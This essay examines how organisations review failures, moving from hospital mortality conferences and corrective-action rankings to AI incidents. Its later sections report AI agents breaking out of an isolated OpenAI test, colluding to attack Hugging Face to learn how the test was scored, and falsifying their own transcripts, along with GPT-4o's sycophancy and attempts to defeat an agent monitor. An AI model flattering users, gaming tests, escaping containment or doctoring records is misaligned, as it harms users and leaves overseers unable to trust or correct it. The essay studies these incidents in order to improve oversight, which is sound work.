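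Some exceptions seem unavoidable. Protection should not apply when the material reveals a serious danger that is still present, as is the rule in England, or when someone knowingly concealed a risk. The facilitator should explain these limits when introducing the rules at the start, because a protection that people misunderstand may harm trust more than having none.

Until such a law exists, a lab can keep the facts and the discussion in separate documents, but it can't make the discussion notes privileged by labelling them so. It can send the factual timeline and replay results to regulators, customers and the people harmed, with redactions for privacy and security, and keep the discussion notes short. The notes can leave out who argued for what, but nobody can act on them unless they record the decisions, the reasons for them and who will carry them out.

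## Turning findings into completed changes

A decision may not be carried out even when someone is named as responsible for it. The most detailed count of what happens to such decisions comes from the 59 French hospital conferences. François and colleagues spent a year following up each improvement the conferences had decided on. They asked the conference leaders whether staff had made the change, then checked the answers against documents. Seventeen conferences had decided on no improvements, and the other 42 had agreed on a total of 282.

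| What happened to the 282 decisions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Someone was in charge** | 150 | 53% |
| **There was a deadline** | 97 | 34% |
| **Staff carried it out fully** | 187 | 66% |
| **Staff carried it out partly** | 28 | 10% |
| **Staff formally measured its effect** | 35 | 12% |
| **Staff judged its effect informally** | 38 | 13% |

Staff made at least part of the change in 76% of cases, which is surprisingly high given that nobody was in charge of nearly half of the decisions. Many of the changes were modest, though. A quarter involved writing or amending a checklist, protocol or policy, and only 7% provided equipment. For about three decisions in four, nobody checked whether the change had worked, and only eight of the 59 conferences routinely reviewed their earlier decisions.

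*Turning Mortality Discussions Into Process Improvements* (2018) describes how the internal medicine residency programme at Stony Brook, in the United States, set up a standing council of residents, a nurse, a pharmacist, a patient safety officer and others. Council members attend the monthly conference, take over the plans made there and work on them between meetings. The chief resident opens the next conference with a report on their progress. The paper lists several resulting improvements but gives no figures for how many plans were completed or for patient harm.

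### How the French study scored its conferences

François and colleagues gave every decision a score from 0 to 6. A named person in charge earned one point and a deadline another. Partial completion earned one point and full completion two, and evaluation earned points in the same way. Here are two invented decisions about discharge letters that leave out paused drugs:

| | Email reminding doctors to check for paused drugs | Software that blocks a letter if a drug is missing |
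|---|---|---|
| **Person in charge** | The head pharmacist (1) | Nobody (0) |
| **Deadline** | Friday (1) | None (0) |
| **Completion** | Sent to everyone (2) | Running on one of two planned wards (1) |
| **Evaluation** | A formal audit, which finds no improvement (2) | Doctors on the ward say omissions have nearly stopped (1) |
| **Score** | 6 | 2 |

The useless reminder gets the full score because a formal evaluation earns two points whatever its result. The researchers then totaled each conference's scores and compared conferences that had at least 10 points, the median, with the rest. A conference could reach 10 with five completed reminders that nobody had planned or evaluated, while a single flawless redesign would earn only 6.

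Two features of the conferences still predicted a high total after the researchers adjusted for other features. The odds of scoring at least 10 were 2.89 times as high where presenters used a standard format with visual aids (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 5.04), and 3.31 times as high where the conference recorded its decisions (1.54 to 7.1). For a conference that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a high total, an odds ratio of 2.89 means a chance of about 55%.

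The second result is partly circular. The researchers found decisions by reading each conference's documents and watching one of its meetings, so a conference with few written records had fewer decisions to score. The names and deadlines that earned points would also have come from those records. The first result is less circular because standard slides earned no points.

Both intervals also look too narrow. With only 59 conferences, an ordinary logistic regression would give an interval for the standard format whose upper end was at least seven times its lower end. The upper end of the published interval is only three times its lower end. François and colleagues warn that they had too few conferences for the number of features they tested.

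*Assessment of the contribution of morbidity and mortality conferences* (Lecoanet, Vidal-Trecan and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 698 participants at the same hospitals, who were asked whether their conference improved patient safety. In conferences that scored at least 10 points, 68.6% agreed entirely, compared with 59.5% in the others. The score therefore seems to reflect something participants notice, but the difference is small and the survey did not measure safety itself.

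### Weak and strong corrective actions

Safety engineers rank corrective actions by how much they rely on people to remember or to be careful. The US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted such a ranking for hospitals in 2001, and the Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommends it in its guide *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm*.

| Strength | Examples |
|---|---|
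| **Stronger** | Connectors that physically cannot join the wrong tubes; one model of medication pump throughout the hospital; fewer steps in a process |
| **Intermediate** | Checklists; software alerts; more staff at busy times; two nurses who each calculate a dose independently |
| **Weaker** | Warning labels; new policies; training; a second person who looks over the first person's calculation |

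A nurse who recalculates a dose from scratch will probably notice a colleague's mistake, while one who reads through the finished calculation can easily follow the same wrong reasoning. A doctor who reads an AI-drafted letter before signing it is likewise doing the weaker kind of check.

Hospitals mostly choose actions from the lower end of the ranking. Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, classified 1,137 recommendations from 227 root cause analyses in the Australian state of Victoria. They rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak, and 72% of the analyses contained no strong recommendation. In Hong Kong's public hospitals, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, rated 2% of 760 recommendations as strong, 15% as medium and 82% as weak. Training alone accounted for 61%. Although the exact shares depend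 on fairly arbitrary choices, such as the Hong Kong team's decision to count a revised policy as medium but a new one as weak, strong actions were rare in both places.

In *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017) studied 302 analyses from a large teaching hospital in New York State. One analysis shows what a weak action looks like. After a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient, the reviewers concluded that the hospital's sponge-counting policy was effective as written, blamed human error and proposed to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings. Across the hospital's analyses, the most common proposals were training (20%), changes to a process (19.6%) and reinforcement of an existing policy (15.2%). Surgeons continued to leave objects inside patients throughout the eight years studied, although the hospital analysed every case.

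Those repeats don't prove that the weak actions failed, because the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year and might have had more such cases without those actions. The ranking rests mainly on engineering experience in other industries, and Kellogg and colleagues point out that no trial had tested root cause analysis or the solutions it produces. A strong action can also be aimed at the wrong cause. The German surgeons who stopped using a single layer of stitches changed their technique in almost every operation, but leaks still increased the next year.

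A better investigation doesn't automatically lead to stronger actions. England's health service has begun to replace root cause analysis with methods that examine how parts of a system interact. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind from one mental health organisation. The newer reports scored higher for involving patients and families and for taking a systems approach. But 89% of their recommendations fell into the weakest category, which includes training and policy changes, compared with 82% in the older reports. That difference could easily be due to chance, and the newer reports covered only homicides and other deaths, while the older ones covered a wider range of events.

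Reviewers have understandable reasons to choose weak actions. A reminder costs nothing and needs no approval, while a redesign may need money, a supplier and several departments. Kwok, Mah and Pang mention that large changes are difficult to organise and that many reviewers had no training in investigation. In one of their cases, a patient received the wrong dose of an antibiotic after unclear communication between a nurse, a dispenser and a pharmacist. The reviewers never established what had been unclear, so they could only recommend telling other staff about the incident.

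IHI's guide accepts weak actions as temporary measures while a stronger one is on the way, and recommends at least one strong or intermediate action from each review. A stronger action can be worth attempting even when there is a considerable risk that it will never be finished. Suppose a reminder has a 95% chance of being completed and a software block has a 50% chance. If completed, the reminder prevents 5% of omissions and the block prevents 80%. On average, the reminder prevents about 5% of omissions and the block 40%, but a department that looked only at its completion rate would choose the reminder.

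### Writing and tracking action items

Google engineers Lunney, Lueder and Beyer (2017) reviewed thousands of the company's postmortems and, in *Postmortem Action Items*, named lack of follow-up as the most common failing. They recommend that each action item start with a verb, lead to a useful result, cover a narrow piece of work and make clear when it is finished. "Investigate monitoring for this scenario" starts with a verb but names no result, so an engineer can't tell when the work is done. They would replace it with an item to add an alert for whenever more than 1% of a service's responses are errors.

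Every item also needs an owner, even if that person's first job is to find somebody more suitable. IHI's guide recommends choosing one person with the authority and resources to make the change, because committee members can each assume that another member is doing it. Lunney and colleagues warn against assigning work to another team without asking. Otherwise, a lab's product staff might decide in a review that the training team should fix a problem, and the training team might not find out until the item is overdue.

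Google ranks action items from P0, for work without which the incident is very likely to recur, to P3, for trivial risks. Any incident that users noticed must produce at least one P0 or P1 item. High-priority items get finished sooner on average, but the P1 items that are still unfinished have been open almost as long as the unfinished P3 items. A high priority seems to help mostly at the beginning, and an item that isn't finished early can stay open whatever its priority. Google's vice-presidents and directors therefore regularly review the important items.

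Lunney and colleagues also advise owners to close items that nobody will ever have time for. If half the items on a list of 200 will never be done, the other half are harder to find. For a serious failure, it would be sensible for a senior manager to sign off on closing an item and give a reason, so that the company can tell later whether it accepted a risk or forgot about it.

An organisation needs to track whether a change worked as well as whether it was completed. IHI's guide distinguishes a process measure, which shows whether people are doing the new thing, from an outcome measure, which shows whether it helps. For example, a hospital that introduces technology to get staff to clean their hands could observe 100 encounters with patients in a week and expect staff to clean their hands in 95 of them. It could then look for a 20% fall in the infections that staff pass on. Measuring that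 fall takes far longer than a week, so a hospital that closes the item after checking hand cleaning won't know whether infections fell.

### Whether tracking fixes crowds out learning

Some software safety researchers think companies already focus too much on lists of fixes. In his ACM Queue article on postmortem documents, J. Paul Reed reports a survey in which 91% of respondents called collecting and recording fixes the core purpose of their reviews. He argues that these fixes often address a situation that will never recur in the same form, and that while people debate them, they aren't asking what each team believed about the system or what pressures it was under. The most common template he found mainly lets a company record that it did something, with no check on whether the work was finished or useful.

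At the company Reed observed, engineers instead decided on their own team's fixes before the meeting, sometimes completed them beforehand, and spent the meeting explaining their work to one another. They once discovered that a customer support team in another state was handling many security problems but had no way to contact the security engineers. A security incident had followed. He also points to aviation, where crew resource management came from looking for patterns across many accidents. Airlines then changed how crews work together.

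Hospital safety specialists also worry about the number of recommendations. *Why safety recommendations don't always work* (Patient Safety Learning, 2025) summarises a report that lists eight problems, starting with the risk that too many recommendations can overwhelm the people who receive them. The new English investigations may be making this worse. Challinor and colleagues found about 19 recommendations per report, up from about eight under root cause analysis.

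These are good arguments against using the number of closed items as a target. A manager judged on that number will prefer ten reminders to one redesign, and staff will learn to propose only what they can finish by the end of the month. But the arguments are weaker against tracking. The support team's isolation ended because somebody introduced the two groups, set up a channel between them and arranged training, all of which would fit on a list of action items. Understanding the problem led to better items, but the company still had to complete them.

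Teams at Reed's company could also refuse a fix, which is reasonable when the same team has to get up at night to handle the outage and customers lose only a few minutes. When a lab declines to fix a faulty model, the consequences fall on a patient who had no part in the decision. Tracking fixes seems necessary for failures that could injure people. An organisation can limit the damage tracking does to learning by having participants agree on an explanation before anyone proposes fixes. It can also report strong actions separately and count an item as successful only after someone has measured its effect.

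### Ranking changes to AI systems

The hospital ranking applies fairly well to AI, though nobody appears to have tested it there. This adaptation ranks changes by how much they depend on the model, or a busy person, behaving well next time.

| Change | Suggested strength | Discharge letter example |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt edit** | Weak | Tell the model to include paused drugs |
| **Training on the failed case** | Weak to intermediate | Train the model on corrected letters |
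| **Regression test**, which staff rerun on each new version to see whether an old failure has returned | Intermediate | Run 500 test letters that involve paused drugs |
| **Release gate**, a result that a version must achieve before release | Strong if nobody can waive it; otherwise intermediate | Block any version that omits a drug from more than one of the 500 letters |
| **Reduced permissions or a forced constraint** | Strong | Prevent the system from filing a letter until its drugs match the patient's list or a pharmacist approves the difference |

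A prompt edit resembles a memo to staff, but a model may follow it far more consistently than people follow memos. When the UK AI Security Institute's researchers told Mythos 5 not to attack, the share of replays in which it continued fell from 100% to 12%. That is still far too high for an attack on a real person. OpenAI also reports that prompt edits affect a model's output less than further training does.

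Training a model also differs from training staff, because doctors forget and new ones arrive every year, while a model keeps what it learned until it is retrained. But the next round of training may undo the improvement, and the hospital might not find out until another patient was harmed. A regression test guards against this. It ranks only as intermediate because somebody has to act on the result, and a release gate removes some of that discretion.

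Removing a permission is a strong fix because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. An agent that drafts letters and has no internet access can't send a patient's records to a stranger. The restriction works only if it is properly enforced, as the escape from a supposedly isolated test environment at OpenAI showed. Restrictions can also hinder care. An agent without internet access can't look up a new drug, and holding a letter for a pharmacist may keep a patient in hospital for another hour.

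Combining several kinds of change makes sense. If the model omits a drug from 600 letters a month and a prompt edit prevents 90% of the omissions, 60 remain. If a program that compares each letter with the patient's list catches 95% of those, three get through. If someone later rewrites the prompt and accidentally drops the new line, the program would still limit the omissions that get through to about 30. The prompt edit can go live the same afternoon, so it is a good stopgap while engineers build the program.

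### When a fix hides the symptom

A change may remove the sign of a failure and leave its cause in place. Suppose the lab trains the letter-writing model on the case of the missing blood thinner. Reviewers can replay the case to test the fix, but they should also replay cases that differ from it. These results are invented:

| Test | Errors before training | Errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| **The original case:** a blood thinner marked "on hold" | 26 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
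| **Other drugs** marked "on hold" | 25 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| **A blood thinner that the doctor has stopped for good**, which the letter should leave out | 1 of 40 | 14 of 40 |

Someone who looked only at the first row would close the item. The second row shows that the model has learned little about what "on hold" means. The third shows that it now tends to list blood thinners whether or not the patient should take them, which could cause a serious bleed. Even the first row is less reassuring than it looks, because 40 replays can miss a rare failure.

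A fix to the monitoring can mislead in the same way. If a hospital gets too many alerts about missing drugs and raises the threshold for sending one, the number of alerts falls but the omissions continue. The best protection is to have someone other than the fix's owner choose the follow-up cases, without showing them to the owner in advance. Otherwise, engineers may unintentionally tune the model to those cases.

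This problem becomes harder when a lab trains a model against a score. If an automatic grader penalises a behaviour, training will favour whatever lowers the penalty, including versions of the behaviour that the grader doesn't detect.

### OpenAI's reviews of the GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a rare case in which outsiders can compare a lab's published commitments with what it later did. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The updated model praised users excessively, which researchers call sycophancy, and validated their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

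OpenAI published two reviews within a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short, and in it OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, was far more detailed. In a blog post with the same title, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first review "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good outage postmortem.

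According to the second review, engineers had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The results looked good in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release it, which the company later called the wrong decision.

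The table ranks the commitments from both reviews on the adapted scale. "Unclear" means the later documents discussed below don't settle the matter.

| Commitment | Strength | Public evidence of completion |
|---|---|---|
| **Change training and system prompts to discourage sycophancy** | Weak for prompts, intermediate for training | Done for GPT-5 |
| **Give more weight to long-term satisfaction** | Intermediate | Unclear |
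| **Add guardrails for honesty** | Depends on the guardrail | Unclear |
| **Let users choose a personality, and explore democratic input on the default** | Weak as a safeguard | Personalities available; input unclear |
| **Treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a release, even when the numbers look good** | Strong if binding | Unclear |
| **Add sycophancy tests to the release process** | Intermediate | Test results published for GPT-5 |
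| **Let more users test models early, sometimes in an opt-in "alpha" phase** | Intermediate | Unclear |
| **Give hands-on testing more weight** | Weak | Hard for outsiders to check |
| **Improve automated tests, A/B tests and checks against the company's published principles** | Intermediate | Some new tests |
| **Announce even small updates and explain their known limitations** | Weak | Partial |

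Neither review names a person in charge or a deadline for any of these, although OpenAI may have set them internally. Based on the public evidence, most of the commitments would get no points for planning on the French scale.

The best evidence of completed changes comes from training. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), describes how the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were less common by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

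These are large improvements, and OpenAI measured them in actual use, which the French hospitals rarely did. But the card doesn't give the starting rate, so a fall of 69% could mean a drop from 20% of responses to about 6%, or from 1% to 0.3%. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the new reward may not account for the whole change.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement is real. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, argues that training against sycophancy may teach a model to flatter people in ways they don't notice, which would be more dangerous in the long run. It still calls the change a large improvement for now, because the earlier flattery was so blatant. The card doesn't specify whether the grader used in training also produced the test scores. If it did, the scores could have fallen partly because the model learned to flatter in ways that grader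 misses. Asking people who had no part in the training to rate a random sample of conversations would be a better check.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update reduced undesirable responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%, after work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI also extended its tests for the update, adding new sets that included one for emotional reliance on the model. It released the update on 3 October and published the addendum on 27 October, so users had the new version for more than three weeks before they could read these safety results.

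The commitment to block releases over behaviour problems matters most, because the second review describes a release that went ahead despite a warning. Press reports suggest the warning was clearer than OpenAI's account implies. According to the review, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but that managers approved it because users in the A/B test came back more often. That account draws on a New York Times investigation for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*.

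If the reports are right, a sycophancy test alone would probably not have been enough, since managers who overruled the team could have overruled a test score too. OpenAI would also have needed a limit, set before anyone saw the A/B results, that stopped the release automatically or required a named executive to justify an exception in writing. The GPT-5 card's section on sycophancy gives scores but no such limit.

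The commercial pressure behind the decision also continued. The Decoder reports that the version OpenAI restored in April had sycophancy problems too, so the rollback removed only the worst of the behaviour. When GPT-5 replaced the older models in August, many users objected, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how strongly some people had bonded with the older models. In October, according to The Decoder, OpenAI brought back a warmer tone along with the choice of personalities. A warmer tone need not mean more flattery, but a lab should rerun its sycophancy tests after such a change, even if it closed the original action item months earlier.

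## Investigators from outside the organisation

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update and the press reports differ on how clearly staff had warned managers. Readers can't settle the question, because OpenAI both wrote the review and holds the records.

An internal review has this weakness even when everyone involved is honest. Suppose, using invented figures, that bad management contributed to 30% of serious AI incidents. Internal reviewers always clear managers who did nothing wrong, but they also clear 80% of those who were at fault, because the facilitator missed the problem or was afraid to report it. A favourable review should then lower a reader's estimate of the probability of bad management only from 30% to about 26%. If outside investigators cleared only 20% of managers who were at fault, a favourable report would lower it to about 8%. This is why even an accurate internal review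 may do little to reassure outsiders.

A company reviewing its own failure also can't tell whether others have had the same one. All four incidents Anthropic found in its cybersecurity tests happened in exercises built by one supplier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* links breaches at three labs to a single supplier. Reviewers at any one of those labs could reasonably have blamed their own set-up and left the other two exposed.

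METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried to compare companies. In May 2026 it published a collection of 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. The collection shows that more than one lab has this problem, but it can't show which lab has the worst record, because METR depended on what each company shared. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also mentions a "silent exit option", which apparently lets participants withdraw without any announcement.

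### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity test, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

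OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods in unusual detail. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days in its offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to an OpenAI model for their analysis. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

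The extra visits greatly improved the evidence. At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the set probably included too few agents that read the others' messages and did not attack. On the third visit they received 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They also discovered that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was an agent's name.

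To check whether the new set was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked in it for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. Other outside teams could use the same check to test a company's assurance that it has handed over everything relevant. The check depends on having a complete set of messages to sample from, and these investigators knew that agents had sent a small share through other channels.

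The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, and answering it showed that an estimated 30–40% of the test's targets were impossible to attack in the intended way, which drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

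Several other questions were out of scope:

- similar behaviour during training, which had begun in May
- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- how the behaviour arose in training
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked

These limits stopped the investigators from testing at least one promising lead. A researcher told them that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why the agents accepted assignments from one another.

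### Weaknesses in the evidence

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test. They looked for subtler falsification and found none, but could not rule it out because a good forgery would be hard to notice. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Hospital reviewers also have to allow for altered records, but in an AI review, the system under review may have made the alterations. A lab can reduce this risk by keeping a second log that its agents can't access.

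The investigators also couldn't run replays with the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers had no access to it either. Shutting off a dangerous model is sensible, but it prevents the experiments that would show which conditions mattered. A lab could keep such a model in a secure place where only investigators can run it.

The volume of text was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which takes about 50 hours to read. Even if every transcript had been only that long, reading them all would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work.

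Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. It wrote over a thousand pages, made mistakes they didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was assessing. They spot-checked its work but could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They thought a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

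Having a model from another developer analyse some of the same transcripts would have helped, because people could then have read the passages where the two models disagreed. A lab might refuse to send its transcripts to a competitor, but investigators could run a model with downloadable weights on the lab's own computers.

### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics argue that no other industry would call this investigation independent. OpenAI set the dates, approved the questions and could remove any non-public information from the report. It also decides whether the same people can investigate again. These critics say OpenAI gained the good publicity of an outside investigation while keeping the investigators away from its management and training.

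Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They write that METR relies on good relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh experience might discourage other labs from inviting outsiders in. These concerns affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to quote 30 of them word for word in public, so they paraphrased some of the others.

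They also defend the arrangement as "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, answered their questions and supplied more data when they pointed out gaps. They were free to describe the scope and terms publicly, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Without the visit, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

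Each side has a good case about a different part of the work. The published findings are unflattering to OpenAI, so the right to redact evidently didn't suppress the main facts about what the agents did. The report is a much weaker basis for judging why the agents did it or how well OpenAI managed the risk, because the terms excluded most of that.

Some evidence supports the claim about precedent. According to METR's publications list, in October one of its employees and one from Redwood reported on three weeks of attempts to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI was evidently still giving these organisations access. But political pressure had also grown by then, so the August report may not be the reason.

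### The access a root-cause investigation needs

On 28 July, the day before the investigators agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published a much longer list of what such work requires. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should first establish the scope and character of the behaviour, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the company's fixes address those causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests starting with narrower ones to establish basic facts.

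The table compares METR's list with the access at OpenAI and with the agreement that Anthropic announced in September.

| What METR asks for | At OpenAI | In Anthropic's description of its agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Running every model involved** | Only the one behind about 5% of the agents | Not mentioned |
| **Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events** | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents |
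| **Staff interviews** | Nine researchers | Yes, and staff may share confidential information |
| **Searches of training data** for similar behaviour | No | Not mentioned |
| **Retraining experiments** | No | Not mentioned |

METR considers retraining experiments helpful for especially thorough investigations. Engineers would remove part of the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour disappears. This comes closest to a direct test of a cause in training, but it could be very expensive for a large model. Investigators might start with a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training, but the results might not match those of retraining the large model in full.

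Even full access may not reveal a single root cause, as Anthropic found with its own training records. Outsiders could still usefully check whether that conclusion is sound, even if they can't improve on it.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four of Anthropic's incidents and initially runs for eight weeks. The two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. Preparing for the investigation led Anthropic's staff to discover the fourth incident.

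METR does not appear to have published its findings yet. Its list of updates from 23 November has no report on these incidents, but the list also leaves out the August report on OpenAI, so the absence is weak evidence.

Anthropic has since gone further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The update requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports such access because outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model, and the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before that stage. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument about timing is sound.

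Outside investigators who get more access to a company may not be able to publish more of what they find. Two other METR projects at Anthropic, neither of them an incident investigation, illustrate this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's own internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and they note that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review but removed nothing. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help competitors.

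Readers of a financial audit can accept a verdict without seeing the receipts, because auditors follow settled methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has no comparable methods for measuring the risk of losing control of a system, so the public should see the evidence instead of having to rely on an evaluator's private judgment. The same applies to explanations of an incident. Two competent teams could read the same transcript and disagree about why an agent acted, and a reader who sees only one team's verdict won't know about the disagreement.

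Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to the whole arrangement, arguing that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and that METR's staff are too close to the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, which might oblige an accountant in the same position to decline the job, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff.

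Money is the easiest of these problems to fix. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, so it could have covered the $400,000 of model use at OpenAI from its own funds. Social ties are harder to avoid while so few people have the necessary skills. A lab can always end a voluntary arrangement, but it could sign a contract that guarantees outside investigators access for a fixed period after any serious incident. The contract could also limit redactions to named categories and provide for an outside arbitrator to settle disputes.

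### What an accident board could add

Some investigators avoid depending on the labs by working without their permission. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* reports on traces that AI agents leave on the public internet. No company can redact this evidence, but there is much less of it. One entry from October describes what may be agents searching old newspapers, and lists the model and its operator as unknown.

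A public board with legal powers could have access as well as independence. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena documents and witnesses and inspect wreckage. With similar powers, investigators at OpenAI could have demanded the main model's training records and the transcripts from after 13 July. Congress separated the safety board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could freely criticise the department's regulators.

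The board still needs help from the companies it investigates. It asks aircraft makers and airlines to supply engineers who know the equipment, but it keeps their lawyers out of the investigation and decides the probable cause itself. An AI board would probably need the same arrangement, since few people outside an AI lab understand how the lab trains its models.

The transportation board also has no power to punish, since the Federal Aviation Administration handles fines and licences. The authorities now questioning labs can seek or impose penalties, so a lab's lawyers will want to check every answer. Separating investigation from punishment doesn't remove the fear of punishment altogether, because a regulator can still open its own case after reading a public report.

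Finally, the board tracks what happens to its recommendations. The transportation secretary has 90 days to answer those addressed to the department, and the board publishes and rates the replies. By contrast, outsiders have to piece together from later documents what happened to OpenAI's commitments after the GPT-4o update. A lab could publish a similar list without waiting for a law, showing each recommendation, the lab's reply, a deadline and evidence of completion.

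Public tracking can expose inaction but can't end it. *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that in July the board's chair was still urging Congress to resolve a months-long standoff over competing safety measures. Flying has become much safer since Congress created the board in the 1960s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too, so the fall in crashes doesn't measure the board's contribution.

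The closest American precedent in software is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022. It had no power to compel evidence, yet in 2024 it blamed a breach of Microsoft's email service on a series of avoidable errors and called the company's security culture inadequate. An internal review can rarely make that kind of judgment on leadership. In January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were investigating intrusions into American phone networks. A new board would therefore need protection from the government as well as from the companies.

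In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) argues that the government should examine systemic failures to inform regulation. Congress can already issue subpoenas, but its committees have many other duties and few staff who could replay an AI incident. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a November proposal for a dedicated body.

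An outside board couldn't investigate every AI failure, so it would do best to focus on the most serious cases and on patterns across companies, such as the breaches linked to one test supplier. It should probably not run hazardous tests of its own, because it might then have to investigate itself, as the UK's AISI did.

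## Reviews by organisations that use AI built by others

A national board would leave most AI failures to be reviewed by the organisations where they happen, many of which bought their AI from somebody else. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes a near miss at a hospital in Nevada, where an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, prompted staff to give fluids to a dialysis patient. The nurse reportedly objected that the fluids could cause a dangerous overload, and a doctor ordered a different treatment. In a case review, the staff could have explained who read the alert, what they took it to mean and why the nurse disagreed, but the database lists the alert's developer as unknown.

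### What a deployer can and cannot see

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used AI to predict things such as patients' risks, according to *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, a US government survey. Of those, 80% got at least some of it from the vendor of their electronic records. Such a hospital knows what happened to the patient and can find out what staff did with the AI's output, but it often lacks the model's version history, reasoning text and training details. The vendor may lack some of these too if it built its product on a lab's model.

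Hospitals usually can't retrain a model they have bought, but the company Epic, for example, lets them adjust the second version of its widely used sepsis model to their own past patients. Half of the hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024 had developed some of it themselves.

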